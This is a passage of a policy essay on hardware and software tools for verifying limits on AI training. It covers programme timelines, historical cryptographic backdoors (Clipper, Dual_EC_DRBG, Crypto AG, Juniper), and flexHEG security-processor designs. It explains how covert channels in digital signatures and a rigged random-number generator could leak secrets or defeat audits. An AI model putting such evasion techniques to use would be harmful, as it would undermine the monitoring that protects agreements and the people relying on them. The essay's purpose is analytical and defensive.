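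The government mostly paid for vaccines that companies developed and made. It backed several vaccines based on different technologies before knowing which would work. It also ordered doses in advance, so that factories could start production during the trials. Pfizer paid for its own research, but the government promised $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Two other companies in the programme, AstraZeneca and Sanofi, never got US authorisation for their vaccines. The government accepted such losses in order to get vaccines sooner.

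The US government also told the vaccine companies early what counted as success. In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration said that a COVID-19 vaccine should prevent disease, or make it less severe, in at least 50% of the people who received it, so companies could design their trials around that figure. Nobody has set a comparable target for pacing tools, such as the maximum size of a hidden training run that a meter may miss.

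Warp Speed is an optimistic model for AI verification. The programme spent more than $10 billion and built on decades of research, including the government's own work on the vaccine that Moderna produced. It also had unusual political support, since the same president who now opposes AI regulation wanted a vaccine as soon as possible. Testing a vaccine is also easier than testing a verification tool, which has to withstand people who study it to find a way around it. The companies could calculate how well a vaccine worked from trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, but if a red team fails to break a meter in seven months, another team might still succeed.

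### How much time is there?

IFP cites forecasts by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research will be fully automated in 2028, and a simple model from METR that predicts AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Both forecasts date from August 2026 or earlier. Amodei's account in September of a sharp speed-up makes 2028 somewhat easier to believe, although he leads Anthropic, one of the companies whose leaders forecast that date.

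The table shows when a programme starting on 1 January 2027 would finish if it took as long as each earlier programme.

| Programme | Start and finish | Time taken | Finish if begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the June order | 2 June to 1 August 2026 | 60 days | March 2027 |
| Operation Warp Speed, first vaccine | 15 May to 11 December 2020 | 7 months | July 2027 |
| AES | September 1997 to November 2001 | 4 years 2 months | March 2031 |
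| Quantum-resistant standards | December 2016 to August 2024 | 7 years 8 months | August 2034 |

A competition as slow as the quantum-resistant one would miss both forecast dates. One as fast as AES would meet METR's date but miss the companies' date, even if builders started from the winning design in early 2030 without waiting for the final standard. Only a programme much closer to the pace of Warp Speed would be ready before 2028. These comparisons are rough, because a cipher, a vaccine and a power meter are different things to build. But they suggest that the usual way of setting a technical standard is too slow if the companies' forecast is right.

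### Would private builders be faster?

Private projects can be slow too. Lucid Computing's 18-month test in Europe will take more than twice as long as Warp Speed took to produce its first authorised vaccine, and it will cover only two servers. Companies can also change direction as abruptly as governments, for instance when a new product needs chips they had set aside for testing.

Government money can be more patient, as Project Vela showed, but patience is less valuable if the tools have to work by 2028.

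Companies, non-profits and governments can work at the same time. Suppose a government needs 18 months to decide what a tool must prove, a private team needs 12 months to build it, and outside tests take another 6. If the team waits for the requirements, the tool is ready after 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 months. If it starts at once and guesses the requirements correctly, the tool is ready after 18 + 6 = 24 months.

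If the guess is wrong, the team has to rebuild the tool after month 18 and finishes in month 36, the same as if it had waited. If the probability of a wrong guess is *w*, the expected time is 24 + 12*w* months, or 30 months at even odds. Starting early can therefore waste a year of engineering, but in this example it never delays the tool.

IFP recommends the same approach on a larger scale, with DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the proposed consortium making "multiple parallel bets". It also wants prize competitions, which avoid some of the slow procedure. A 2010 law lets US agencies create prizes that a non-profit administers and private donors fund. For the simpler prizes, the organisers would publish a problem and pay whoever solves it, so there would be no contracts to negotiate in advance.

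Leaving the government out may save less time than it seems. The private team in the example could finish its device in month 12 and skip the official tests. If a foreign government then insisted on its own year-long examination, nobody could use the device in an agreement until month 24. It would be better to let the future users examine the design while engineers are still working on it.

### Which government roles cause the delay?

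A government role causes delay mainly when no one else can do the job in the meantime. If Congress is slow to pay for a test cluster, a foundation or several AI companies can buy one. If CAISI has no permanent director, a non-profit can organise the meetings. The project loses some money and influence when the government is slow at these two jobs, but the work can continue.

Designing and building the tool inside a government agency would cause more delay. The agency would have to get a budget, hire specialists who can earn much more at AI companies, and buy the chips before it could start. If the design were classified, the agency would also have to wait for security clearances. A change of priorities could then end the project, while a private team with several funders could continue if one withdrew.

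Red teaming takes time, but much of that time is well spent, as the broken Rainbow and SIKE designs show. Government red teams can start testing early prototypes while the builders improve the next version. The same tests would take much longer if the teams waited for a finished product.

Delays from requirements and certification are harder to avoid, because a tool for an international agreement can't go into use until the governments involved accept it. Publishing draft requirements early and letting more than one laboratory do the tests would help. If the government also held the keys that make a device's reports valid, a late decision could leave finished devices unusable.

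If a government hesitates to order a slowdown, the slowdown is delayed, but engineers can still finish the tools. An official who wants to stall the tools has the most power to do so if no one else can certify them, and very little if the official is one of several funders.

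## Could a government hide features in the tools?

A government that builds a pacing tool could hide a backdoor in it, a secret feature that lets the government spy through the tool, weaken it or switch it off. Pacing tools would be tempting places for a backdoor because some have to sit next to the computers that hold an AI company's most valuable secrets.

### What a hidden feature could do

One use of a hidden feature is to leak secrets. A network tap receives all of a data centre's traffic but should send out only a short report. If it sent a second stream of data, the operator would probably notice, so a careful designer would hide the secrets inside the report. Monitoring devices sign their reports digitally to prevent forgery, and some common signature methods use a fresh random number each time. A rigged device could put encrypted data in place of that number. The signature would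 look normal to the operator, but anyone who knew the signing key could recover the number and read the data.

This trick comes from arms control. In 1978 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, studied a plan to let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 American silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons realised that the plan's signed messages could carry hidden bits. Ten bits would be enough to identify one silo, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In this case the flaw would have helped the Soviet Union, and the American planners had not intended it.

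A network tap that sends one signed report a minute and hides 256 bits in each could leak about 17 megabytes a year this way. At that rate, it would need nearly 60,000 years to copy a model that fills a terabyte, but it could leak a 50-kilobyte description of a new training method, about 20 pages of text, in 26 hours. The tap would first have to find the description in the traffic. A power meter could not leak either, because it has no access to the data.

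A hidden feature could also disable chips remotely. Some researchers want to build this function openly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that run only while they have a valid licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building an off-switch into the chip and mentions schemes that would require several parties to approve a chip's use. A hidden version would let one government bypass the other parties. That government could threaten to shut down a rival's data centres during a trade dispute or a war, and so could anyone who stole the code.

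The third danger is a tool that fails to detect its builder's own violations. Random audits of a data centre's log, for example, work only if the operator can't predict which hours the auditors will pick. An operator who could predict them would put the false entries in other hours, and the auditors would find nothing, however many hours they re-ran. This concern is realistic because the US government once issued a standard for generating random numbers whose designers could probably predict the output.

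### Where a feature could enter

A government could get a hidden feature into a tool without building the tool itself. The feature could enter at any of five or more stages, which different people control.

| Stage | How a feature could enter | Who controls the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The specification calls for a weak method, or sets a tolerance that lets certain work pass | Whoever writes the standard |
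| Design | The circuits or code do something that the documents leave out | The designer and the suppliers of ready-made parts |
| Manufacture | The finished device differs from the design | The factory, and anyone who handles the device before installation |
| Keys | Somebody keeps a copy of the device's secret codes | Whoever creates or stores the codes |
| Updates | A later change adds a feature or makes an existing one easier to use | Whoever can approve new software or revise the standard |

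### Who has raised this worry about AI?

Several people who work on these tools have warned about hidden features and other misuse. O'Gara, Kulp and their co-authors warn that careless use of hardware mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and that companies may fear for their trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on functions inside chips, and discusses how to detect hardware backdoors at scale. It also warns that verification could concentrate information and power. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes security devices with fully open designs so that all parties could trust them. Chinese officials have voiced suspicions that Nvidia's existing chips contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

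None of these sources reports a hidden feature in a pacing tool. Hardly any pacing tools are finished, so the claim that the US government would hide features in them rests mostly on an analogy with cryptography. The analogy is fairly close, because pacing tools depend on the same parts as encryption products, including secret keys, random numbers and digital signatures, and some of the same agencies would probably help to specify or test them.

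### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip, later known as Clipper, that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police decrypt them. The government disclosed this access, so the case is mainly evidence of how well such access works and how customers react when they know about it.

The NSA designed the chip around a secret cipher called Skipjack. Two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit key for each call and used it to scramble the conversation. Each chip also had a serial number and a permanent 80-bit key, *K*. The programmers split *K* into two parts:

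*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two parts bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Neither part alone gives any information about *K*. NIST would store one part and an office in the Treasury would store the other, so that no agency could listen to calls on its own.

At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the key for that call, encrypted with *K*, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors and forgeries. The chip then encrypted the whole block with a key common to all Clipper chips. Investigators with legal authority to listen could decrypt the block, read the serial number, get both parts of *K* from the two offices and use them to recover the key for the call. To stop people from leaving out the block, the receiving chip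 decrypted a call only if the checksum was correct.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. Using a prototype card with the same scheme, Blaze could find a passing block in less than an hour on average. A user could send this fake block in place of the real one. The other chip would accept it, and the NSA's cipher would still fully protect the call, but investigators who opened the block would get a useless key.

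The government had already invited five outside cryptographers to examine Skipjack. In 1993 they reported no significant risk that it could be broken by a shortcut. Blaze's discovery didn't contradict them, because the flaw was in the access mechanism around the cipher. A review of a pacing tool could miss a flaw in the same way if the government chose the reviewers and showed them only one component.

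Clipper failed mainly because few people wanted it. Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed it, and free encryption software was already spreading. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American investigators could listen in on. The government bought most of the Clipper telephones that AT&T sold, and by 1996 the project had effectively ended. A law or treaty could solve the demand problem by forcing companies to install a pacing tool, but a company that distrusted the tool would have a strong motive to look for a way around it, like the one Blaze found for Clipper.

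### How Dual_EC_DRBG worked

Encryption needs numbers that an attacker can't predict. Computers usually produce them with a generator, a program that stretches a short random input into a long sequence. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was far slower than the alternatives. The standard listed two NIST employees as its authors. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) uses emails and later statements by one of the employees to show that the NSA had supplied Dual_EC_DRBG.

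The generator uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding *s* copies of a point *Q* gives a point written *sQ*. A computer can calculate *sQ* quickly even if *s* has dozens of digits, but finding *s* from *Q* and *sQ* should take far too long to be practical.

The standard specified two public points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. With *x*( ) standing for the first coordinate of a point, each step is:

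output = *x*(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

next state = *x*(*sP*)

Someone who sees the output can't work out *s*, so the next output should look unpredictable. But suppose whoever chose the two points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That is easy to arrange by picking *Q* and *d* first and calculating *P* from them. Multiplying the point behind the output by *d* then gives:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

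The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state. Whoever knows *d* can therefore turn one output into the next state and calculate everything the generator will produce from then on.

Ordinary multiplication shows how this works. If *Q* is 3 and *d* is 5, then *P* is 15. With a secret state of 7, the output is 7 × 3 = 21 and the next state is 7 × 15 = 105. Someone who knows *d* can multiply 21 by 5 to get the same 105 without learning the 7. Anybody could find *d* here by dividing 15 by 3, but that division is impractical on the elliptic curve, so only whoever chose the points has the shortcut.

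The missing 16 bits are easy to recover. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities, discards those that don't fit the curve and compares the rest with a little more output. *Dual EC DRBG*, Project Bullrun's website about the affair, says the attack needs 32 bytes of output, less than a line of text. It also explains that some real products were harder to attack than others, because programs expose different amounts of the generator's output and some contained mistakes.

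The same method would defeat a random audit. If auditors used this generator to choose which chip-hours to re-run, an operator who knew *d* and saw the raw numbers for one month could calculate the next month's selection in advance. The published audit method, the meters and the log would all look sound.

### Seven years of warnings

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, made the problem public at a conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they showed that a number linking *P* and *Q* had to exist and that the standard didn't explain where *Q* came from, but they did not accuse anyone of having the number. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number,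 or ever would, and kept the generator in the standard.

Emails that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce show that John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* came from as early as October 2004. Don Johnson, who was working on a parallel industry standard, answered that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. Whoever made *Q* that way could have kept the private key, which is the number that opens the backdoor. Johnson added that there was another way to generate *Q*, but that the NSA had rejected it and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood the significance at the time.

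Kelsey's notes on an early draft also suggest why NIST didn't resist. In a passage on this type of generator, he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could check it. NIST was vouching for mathematics that it relied on the NSA to judge. CAISI could end up in the same position if it had to certify pacing tools without its own specialists.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also failed to keep the backdoor out. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved a draft ISO standard for random numbers that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. The United States objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement that included it, and ISO adopted a standard with the generator in 2005. According to Project Bullrun, the June 2006 text of NIST's own version made the backdoor hard to use when a program mixed extra input into the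 generator, but a change in March 2007 removed this difficulty.

On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described a programme to weaken commercial encryption, and the *Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in RSA's BSAFE software. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency kept *d*, but the memos, the emails and the reported payment make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

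*The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes that, within two weeks of the first reports, RSA advised its customers to stop using the generator. NIST also advised against it that month. It removed the generator from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and published the final version without it in June 2015, almost eight years after the Microsoft researchers' talk. Dozens of commercial software libraries had included the generator, although cryptographers had long considered it discredited.

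Someone other than its original owner could also take over the backdoor. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, had used the generator with its own value of *Q*. In December 2015 Juniper disclosed that somebody had secretly altered its firewall software. Outside researchers found that the intruders had replaced *Q*, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic if they knew the number behind the new *Q*. The intruders had to change little else in the generator. A government that hides a feature in a pacing tool runs the same risk that a rival will find and use it.

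### Crypto AG

During the Cold War, a government that distrusted American encryption could buy machines from Crypto AG, a private company in neutral Switzerland, and more than 120 countries did so. In February 2020, *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on internal histories by the intelligence services, revealed that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies had hidden their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein.

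The two services had the company sell machines with ciphers that the services could break. According to the *Post*, these machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Most employees knew nothing about the arrangement. A few engineers noticed that the ciphers were weaker than they should have been, but managers blocked their attempts to improve them.

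Customers had some warning. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. After his release, Bühler told journalists he suspected the company had ties to intelligence services, and newspapers investigated. Several governments suspended their contracts, but many kept buying. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993.

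Crypto AG might have reassured someone who wants to keep the US government away from pacing tools, because it was a private foreign company whose home country belonged to neither military alliance. But its customers could not fully examine the ciphers or find out who owned the company, so they relied on its reputation. Publishing the names of owners and funders would make a repeat harder, but it would not reveal a secret payment to a supplier or a weakness in a standard part that the company had bought in good faith.

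### How much did open review help?

Outsiders found the flaws fastest when they had the most to examine. Blaze used a working prototype to expose the weakness in Clipper's access mechanism about a year after the announcement. The Microsoft researchers described the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG 14 months after NIST published the final text. Crypto AG sold closed machines, and its owners kept their secret for about 50 years.

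Three cases can't establish a rule, and these aren't a random sample, since historians can only study hidden features that somebody has found. Open review also helps only if people act on what it finds. Dual_EC_DRBG's equations were public, yet the generator stayed in products because software makers followed the official standard and customers rarely checked which generator they were using. The open AES competition avoided this problem because researchers attacked the candidate ciphers before one became the standard. For a pacing tool, it would therefore matter who can remove a suspect component and how quickly, as well as who can inspect it.

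The cases also weaken the argument that companies and non-profits can avoid hidden features by building the tools without the government. RSA was a private company, Crypto AG had no visible connection to the United States, and Juniper had chosen its own *Q*. A government with no official role in a project can still write a standard that the engineers follow, pay a supplier or intercept a delivery. Excluding government engineers removes one route, which is worth doing where a suspicious partner would otherwise refuse the tool, but the builders would still have to check the others.

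### Agencies that protect and exploit

The NSA both protects the US government's communications and breaks into other countries'. These jobs conflict, because a flaw in a widely used product puts the government's own communications at risk but also helps the NSA break into foreign ones. Britain's GCHQ has the same two jobs.

The NSA's influence on the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that AES later replaced, was mixed. IBM designed the cipher in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and outsiders suspected a backdoor in its tables of constants. Around 1990, the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known about the method and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. But the NSA had also convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, and the cipher eventually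 had to be replaced because its key was too short.

In December 2013 President Obama's review group on surveillance recommended moving the NSA's protective arm into a separate agency. The government didn't do so, and in 2016 the NSA announced a reorganisation that brought its protective and surveillance arms closer together.

This conflict would affect any government red team for pacing tools, including the one that IFP proposes. A team that finds a way to fool a meter would have to choose between telling the builders and keeping the method for use abroad. The US government has a formal procedure for making such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that it is biased. Before testing starts, the builders could at least ask for an agreement that the team will report every flaw to them.

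### The NSA and the AI companies in December 2026

AI companies now face the same conflict. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods.

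Their statement doesn't mention a pause. Two days earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds that Google also paused such work at the NSA's request. According to its unnamed sources, the agency is considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important code-breaking results first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. The NSA has pushed back on the reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

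There are good protective reasons for secrecy here. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA's public warning that the discoveries affect encryption now in use. An agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would hardly have told everyone to replace the encryption. Altman said the government was right to make the decisions about such research. But Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

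These reports don't show that the NSA has put a hidden feature into an AI tool, but they matter for pacing tools because signed meter readings and chip certificates also depend on cryptography. If an American researcher found a way to forge a meter's signature, and the NSA had a right to see such results first, it would know about the flaw before the meter's foreign users did. American operators could use the flaw to send false readings in the meantime. The companies say that the weaknesses they found have always existed in the underlying mathematics. A government that discovers such a flaw and stays silent gains as much as if it had planted it, and inspecting the builders would reveal no wrongdoing.

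AI could also make old backdoors available to more people. Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a common elliptic curve, is "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that are not yet practical. Dual_EC_DRBG used P-256 as one of its curves. Anyone who developed a practical attack on it could calculate the NSA's secret number, *d*, from the published points.

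### Would a government sabotage a tool it needs?

A government that wants verification to work has reason not to hide features in its tools. It needs the other side to accept the readings, and a hidden feature could destroy an agreement it values. It may also have to install the same device in its own data centres, where a foreign intelligence service that discovered the feature could use it.

Let *G* be the value of the hidden feature to the state, *L* the loss if the other side discovers it, and *r* the chance of discovery. The state does better with a clean tool if *rL* is greater than *G*. If the agreement is worth ten times as much as the secrets, a clean tool is better when the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. With an open design and many hostile examiners, the chance might well be higher than that, whereas the owners of Crypto AG had good reason to think theirs was much lower.

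This reasoning applies best to a feature that makes a tool miss violations. A government that wants both sides to slow down has no use for such a feature, though it would help a government that wants only its rival to slow down. A feature that leaks information is harder to rule out, because a government could keep an agreement and still want to see its rival's training methods. An honest government might also want an off-switch as insurance in case the other side breaks the agreement.

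The reply also treats the state as a single decision-maker. The diplomats who want a treaty may not know what an intelligence agency has added to the device, and the agency may care more about the information than the treaty. In the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, some of the American agencies that judged whether monitoring could work opposed further limits on testing.

A government has even less incentive to avoid hiding features in tools for its own companies. A foreign power can leave an agreement if it finds a hidden feature, but an American company can't leave American jurisdiction as easily. The government would risk lawsuits and a political scandal, but not the collapse of the arrangement. The reply is therefore most convincing for an international agreement in which both sides use the same tool and can take it apart, and the officials who want the agreement have authority over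 the agencies that would like to exploit it.

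## Can the tools be made so that nobody has to trust the builder?

Testing a pacing tool is less convincing than checking a kitchen scale with a known weight, because a hidden feature in the tool can stay inactive through every test and start working years later. So the people who rely on the tool have to examine how it is built as well as how it behaves. If they could check everything, it would hardly matter whether a government, a company or a rival state had built it.

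The most ambitious proposal for such a tool is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a security processor that some researchers want to attach to every AI chip. They want its design to be open enough that even hostile governments could rely on the same device.

### How a flexHEG would work

A flexHEG consists mainly of a small computer, called a guarantee processor, and a sealed enclosure that protects both it and the AI chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose putting the guarantee processor on the path that data take into and out of the AI chip. It could then check the chip's work against an agreed rule without sending the work to an inspector. If the chip has followed the rule, the processor would sign a certificate confirming this. Some versions could also block work that breaks the rule.

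If the rule limits the size of training runs, a guarantee processor that monitors only one chip can't detect a violation, because each chip does only a tiny share of a large run. David Dalrymple, who helped to develop the idea, suggests labeling each piece of data with a record of the computing used to produce it (Dalrymple, 2025, *flexHEG*). Each guarantee processor would update the record before passing the data on. The chips would exchange data only in encrypted form, so that an operator couldn't remove the record in transit.

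The strength of the enclosure needed depends on what the device guarantees. To prove what a chip did in the past, the enclosure only has to show signs of any break-in, since a cheat would have to open many devices without leaving a trace. Guaranteeing what a chip will do in the future requires more protection, because an owner who no longer cared about getting caught could break the enclosure open and keep using the chip. The enclosure would therefore have to disable the chip permanently as soon as it detected tampering.

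Under Dalrymple's specification, a device's owner can rely on it never to leak or alter the owner's data, whatever software anyone installs later. The rule-making authority can rely on the device to stop forbidden work, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. But the authority has to disclose its rules and is not allowed a secret way to shut down a data centre.

A device that only blocks forbidden work could sit behind a one-way connection, which lets new rules in but no data out. It couldn't leak secrets through that connection, but whoever controlled the rules could stop the chips. A device that only reports has to send data out, but it can't switch off the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concludes that reporting alone would add little to governments' power to restrict computing, and that an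 agreement based on it would probably be more stable. So if reports are enough for an agreement, it makes sense to leave out the ability to block.

### Who could sign an update?

Because the rules are software, governments could update them as AI changes. But whoever can approve an update controls the device, no matter who built it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the device accept an update only if a set number of authorised parties have signed it.

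Aarne and Petrie expect the signatories to be major states or groups of states. The manufacturer would store their public keys in each chip so that it could verify their signatures. In the simplest version, every signatory has to approve a change. Each update would expire after about three months, and the chip would then stop working until its owner installed the next update. This would prevent owners from keeping an older, looser rule, but it would also let one state disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore allow a majority to extend the existing rules. As a last resort, chips could return to a permanent basic rule, such as a limit on how many of them may work together.

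The alternative is to let a large majority change the rules. Suppose there are seven votes and an update needs five. Blocking an update then takes three votes, so a state with two couldn't stop the others from passing a rule against a type of chip that only it uses. Major states would probably insist on a veto for this reason. But vetoes let the state least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be, and getting every state with a veto to agree is slow. Dalrymple wants the rules to be changeable about every ten minutes in an emergency, which several governments could hardly manage unless they had agreed on the emergency rules beforehand.

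An agreement among American companies could have different signatories, such as a federal agency, an independent evaluator and an industry body. If each held one key and every update needed two signatures, none of them could change the rules alone.

### Who paid for the work, and what exists?

The British government was involved from early on. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, commissioned the 2025 reports by Petrie and Aarne. Two of ARIA's staff, Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, had co-written the 2024 report.

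Private donors paid for hardware. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the investor Blake Borgeson $400,000. The largest amounts went to two projects at the company Earendil ($1.3 million) and to Amodo Design ($1.2 million). TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, was to receive $461,000, and four American universities were to receive about $1 million in total. ARIA also offers small grants for speculative research, initially up to £500,000 each. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists one such grant for hardware-level safety verification, but none for building a flexHEG.

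The work is taking longer than its supporters hoped. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, said that a concentrated effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. In August 2026, most verification tools still had no working prototype, and what existed was mainly components and demonstrations. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a project to build a simple version of flexHEG from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It was meant as a starting point and wouldn't meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in detail.

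An essay published by IFP proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million, roughly seven times as much as the private grants. The programme would have public backing and operate in the open. It would aim to build a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry could then turn into a product.

Even a successful prototype would take years to reach most data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build the functions into all the leading AI chips. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034. It would be faster to add a guarantee processor to existing machines, for instance by replacing the card that connects each chip to the network, but an attacker could more easily separate an add-on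 from the chip.

### What can people learn from an open design?

An open design lets people who don't trust the builder look for mistakes and undisclosed functions before a factory makes the device. They may still miss a subtle weakness, so Aarne and Petrie want the builder to justify each design choice against the alternatives. A number that nobody can explain would then be reason to reject the design, even if nobody had found a way to exploit it.

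For software, reviewers can go further and ask for a mathematical proof, which can cover every possible input at once. Ordinary tests cover only some of them. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

This method is called formal verification. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement such as "the program never signs a certificate for a training run above the limit". They then write a proof that the code satisfies it, and a separate program checks every step. Users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a false step would fail the check. They still have to trust the checking program, but it can be much smaller than the software being verified, and different groups can write their own.

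Until recently, the main obstacle to formal verification was the amount of expert work it needed. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with a partner called Theorem, its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs that made the desired property false.

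These results make it much more realistic to demand proofs for the software in a pacing tool. Dalrymple argued in 2025 that software without exploitable bugs required no new mathematics, only a great deal of labour that AI could increasingly take over. Governments are also paying for such work. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is now testing whether AI can make formal methods practical for large-scale cyber defence, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

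But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete or flawed. One of the new proofs covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V, an open standard for processors. It shows that they can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they do one thing at a time. This rules out a common type of security flaw, but a program without memory errors can still report false numbers. A proof could even have confirmed that a program followed the Dual_EC_DRBG standard exactly, although the standard itself contained a backdoor.

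The specification for a pacing tool therefore has to rule out hidden features as well as mistakes. For example, it could require a type of digital signature with only one valid value for each message, so a rigged device would have no random number in which to hide secrets. Reviewers would have to think of each danger and write a rule against it, and the proof would not cover any they missed.

### Is the chip the one in the drawings?

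Proofs about software assume that the chip runs it correctly. Publishing the chip's design doesn't guarantee this, as Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer who builds open hardware, explains in his 2019 talk *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*.

A user can check downloaded software by calculating its hash, a short string of symbols that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash matches the one reviewers published, the user has the file they examined. It is safest to check the exact copy the computer will run, just before running it.

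There is no such test for a chip. Reviewers study the drawings in one place, a factory makes the chip somewhere else, and several companies may handle it before delivery. Somebody could alter it at any point. Running a hash check on the chip doesn't solve the problem either, because an altered chip might give the wrong result.

Part of the answer is to use hardware that is easier to inspect. In *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, a post on his blog bunnie studios, Huang describes the usual approach to trusting a processor with fixed circuits as "I surrender". He prefers a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after delivery. A saboteur at the factory doesn't know which part of the chip will do which job, so a useful alteration is harder to plant. Petrie and Aarne also suggest FPGAs for the guarantee processor, partly because their regular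 structure makes irregularities easier to find.

Open designs have mostly been available for simple chips. Another post by bunnie studios describes a partnership between Google and the company eFabless that made chip designs open down to the transistors. At that time, the partnership covered only manufacturing methods far older than those used for AI chips. A guarantee processor could use older methods because it does much less work than the AI chip. But Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to re-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Enabling the processor to check more of the AI chip's work also makes the processor itself harder to check.

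Enclosures are also difficult to assess because their makers often rely on secrecy. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale in 2025 with the highest rating under a leading government standard for security hardware, and found little public information about how these devices resist tampering. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but it was unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for a flexHEG would also have to let out the large amount of heat an AI chip produces.

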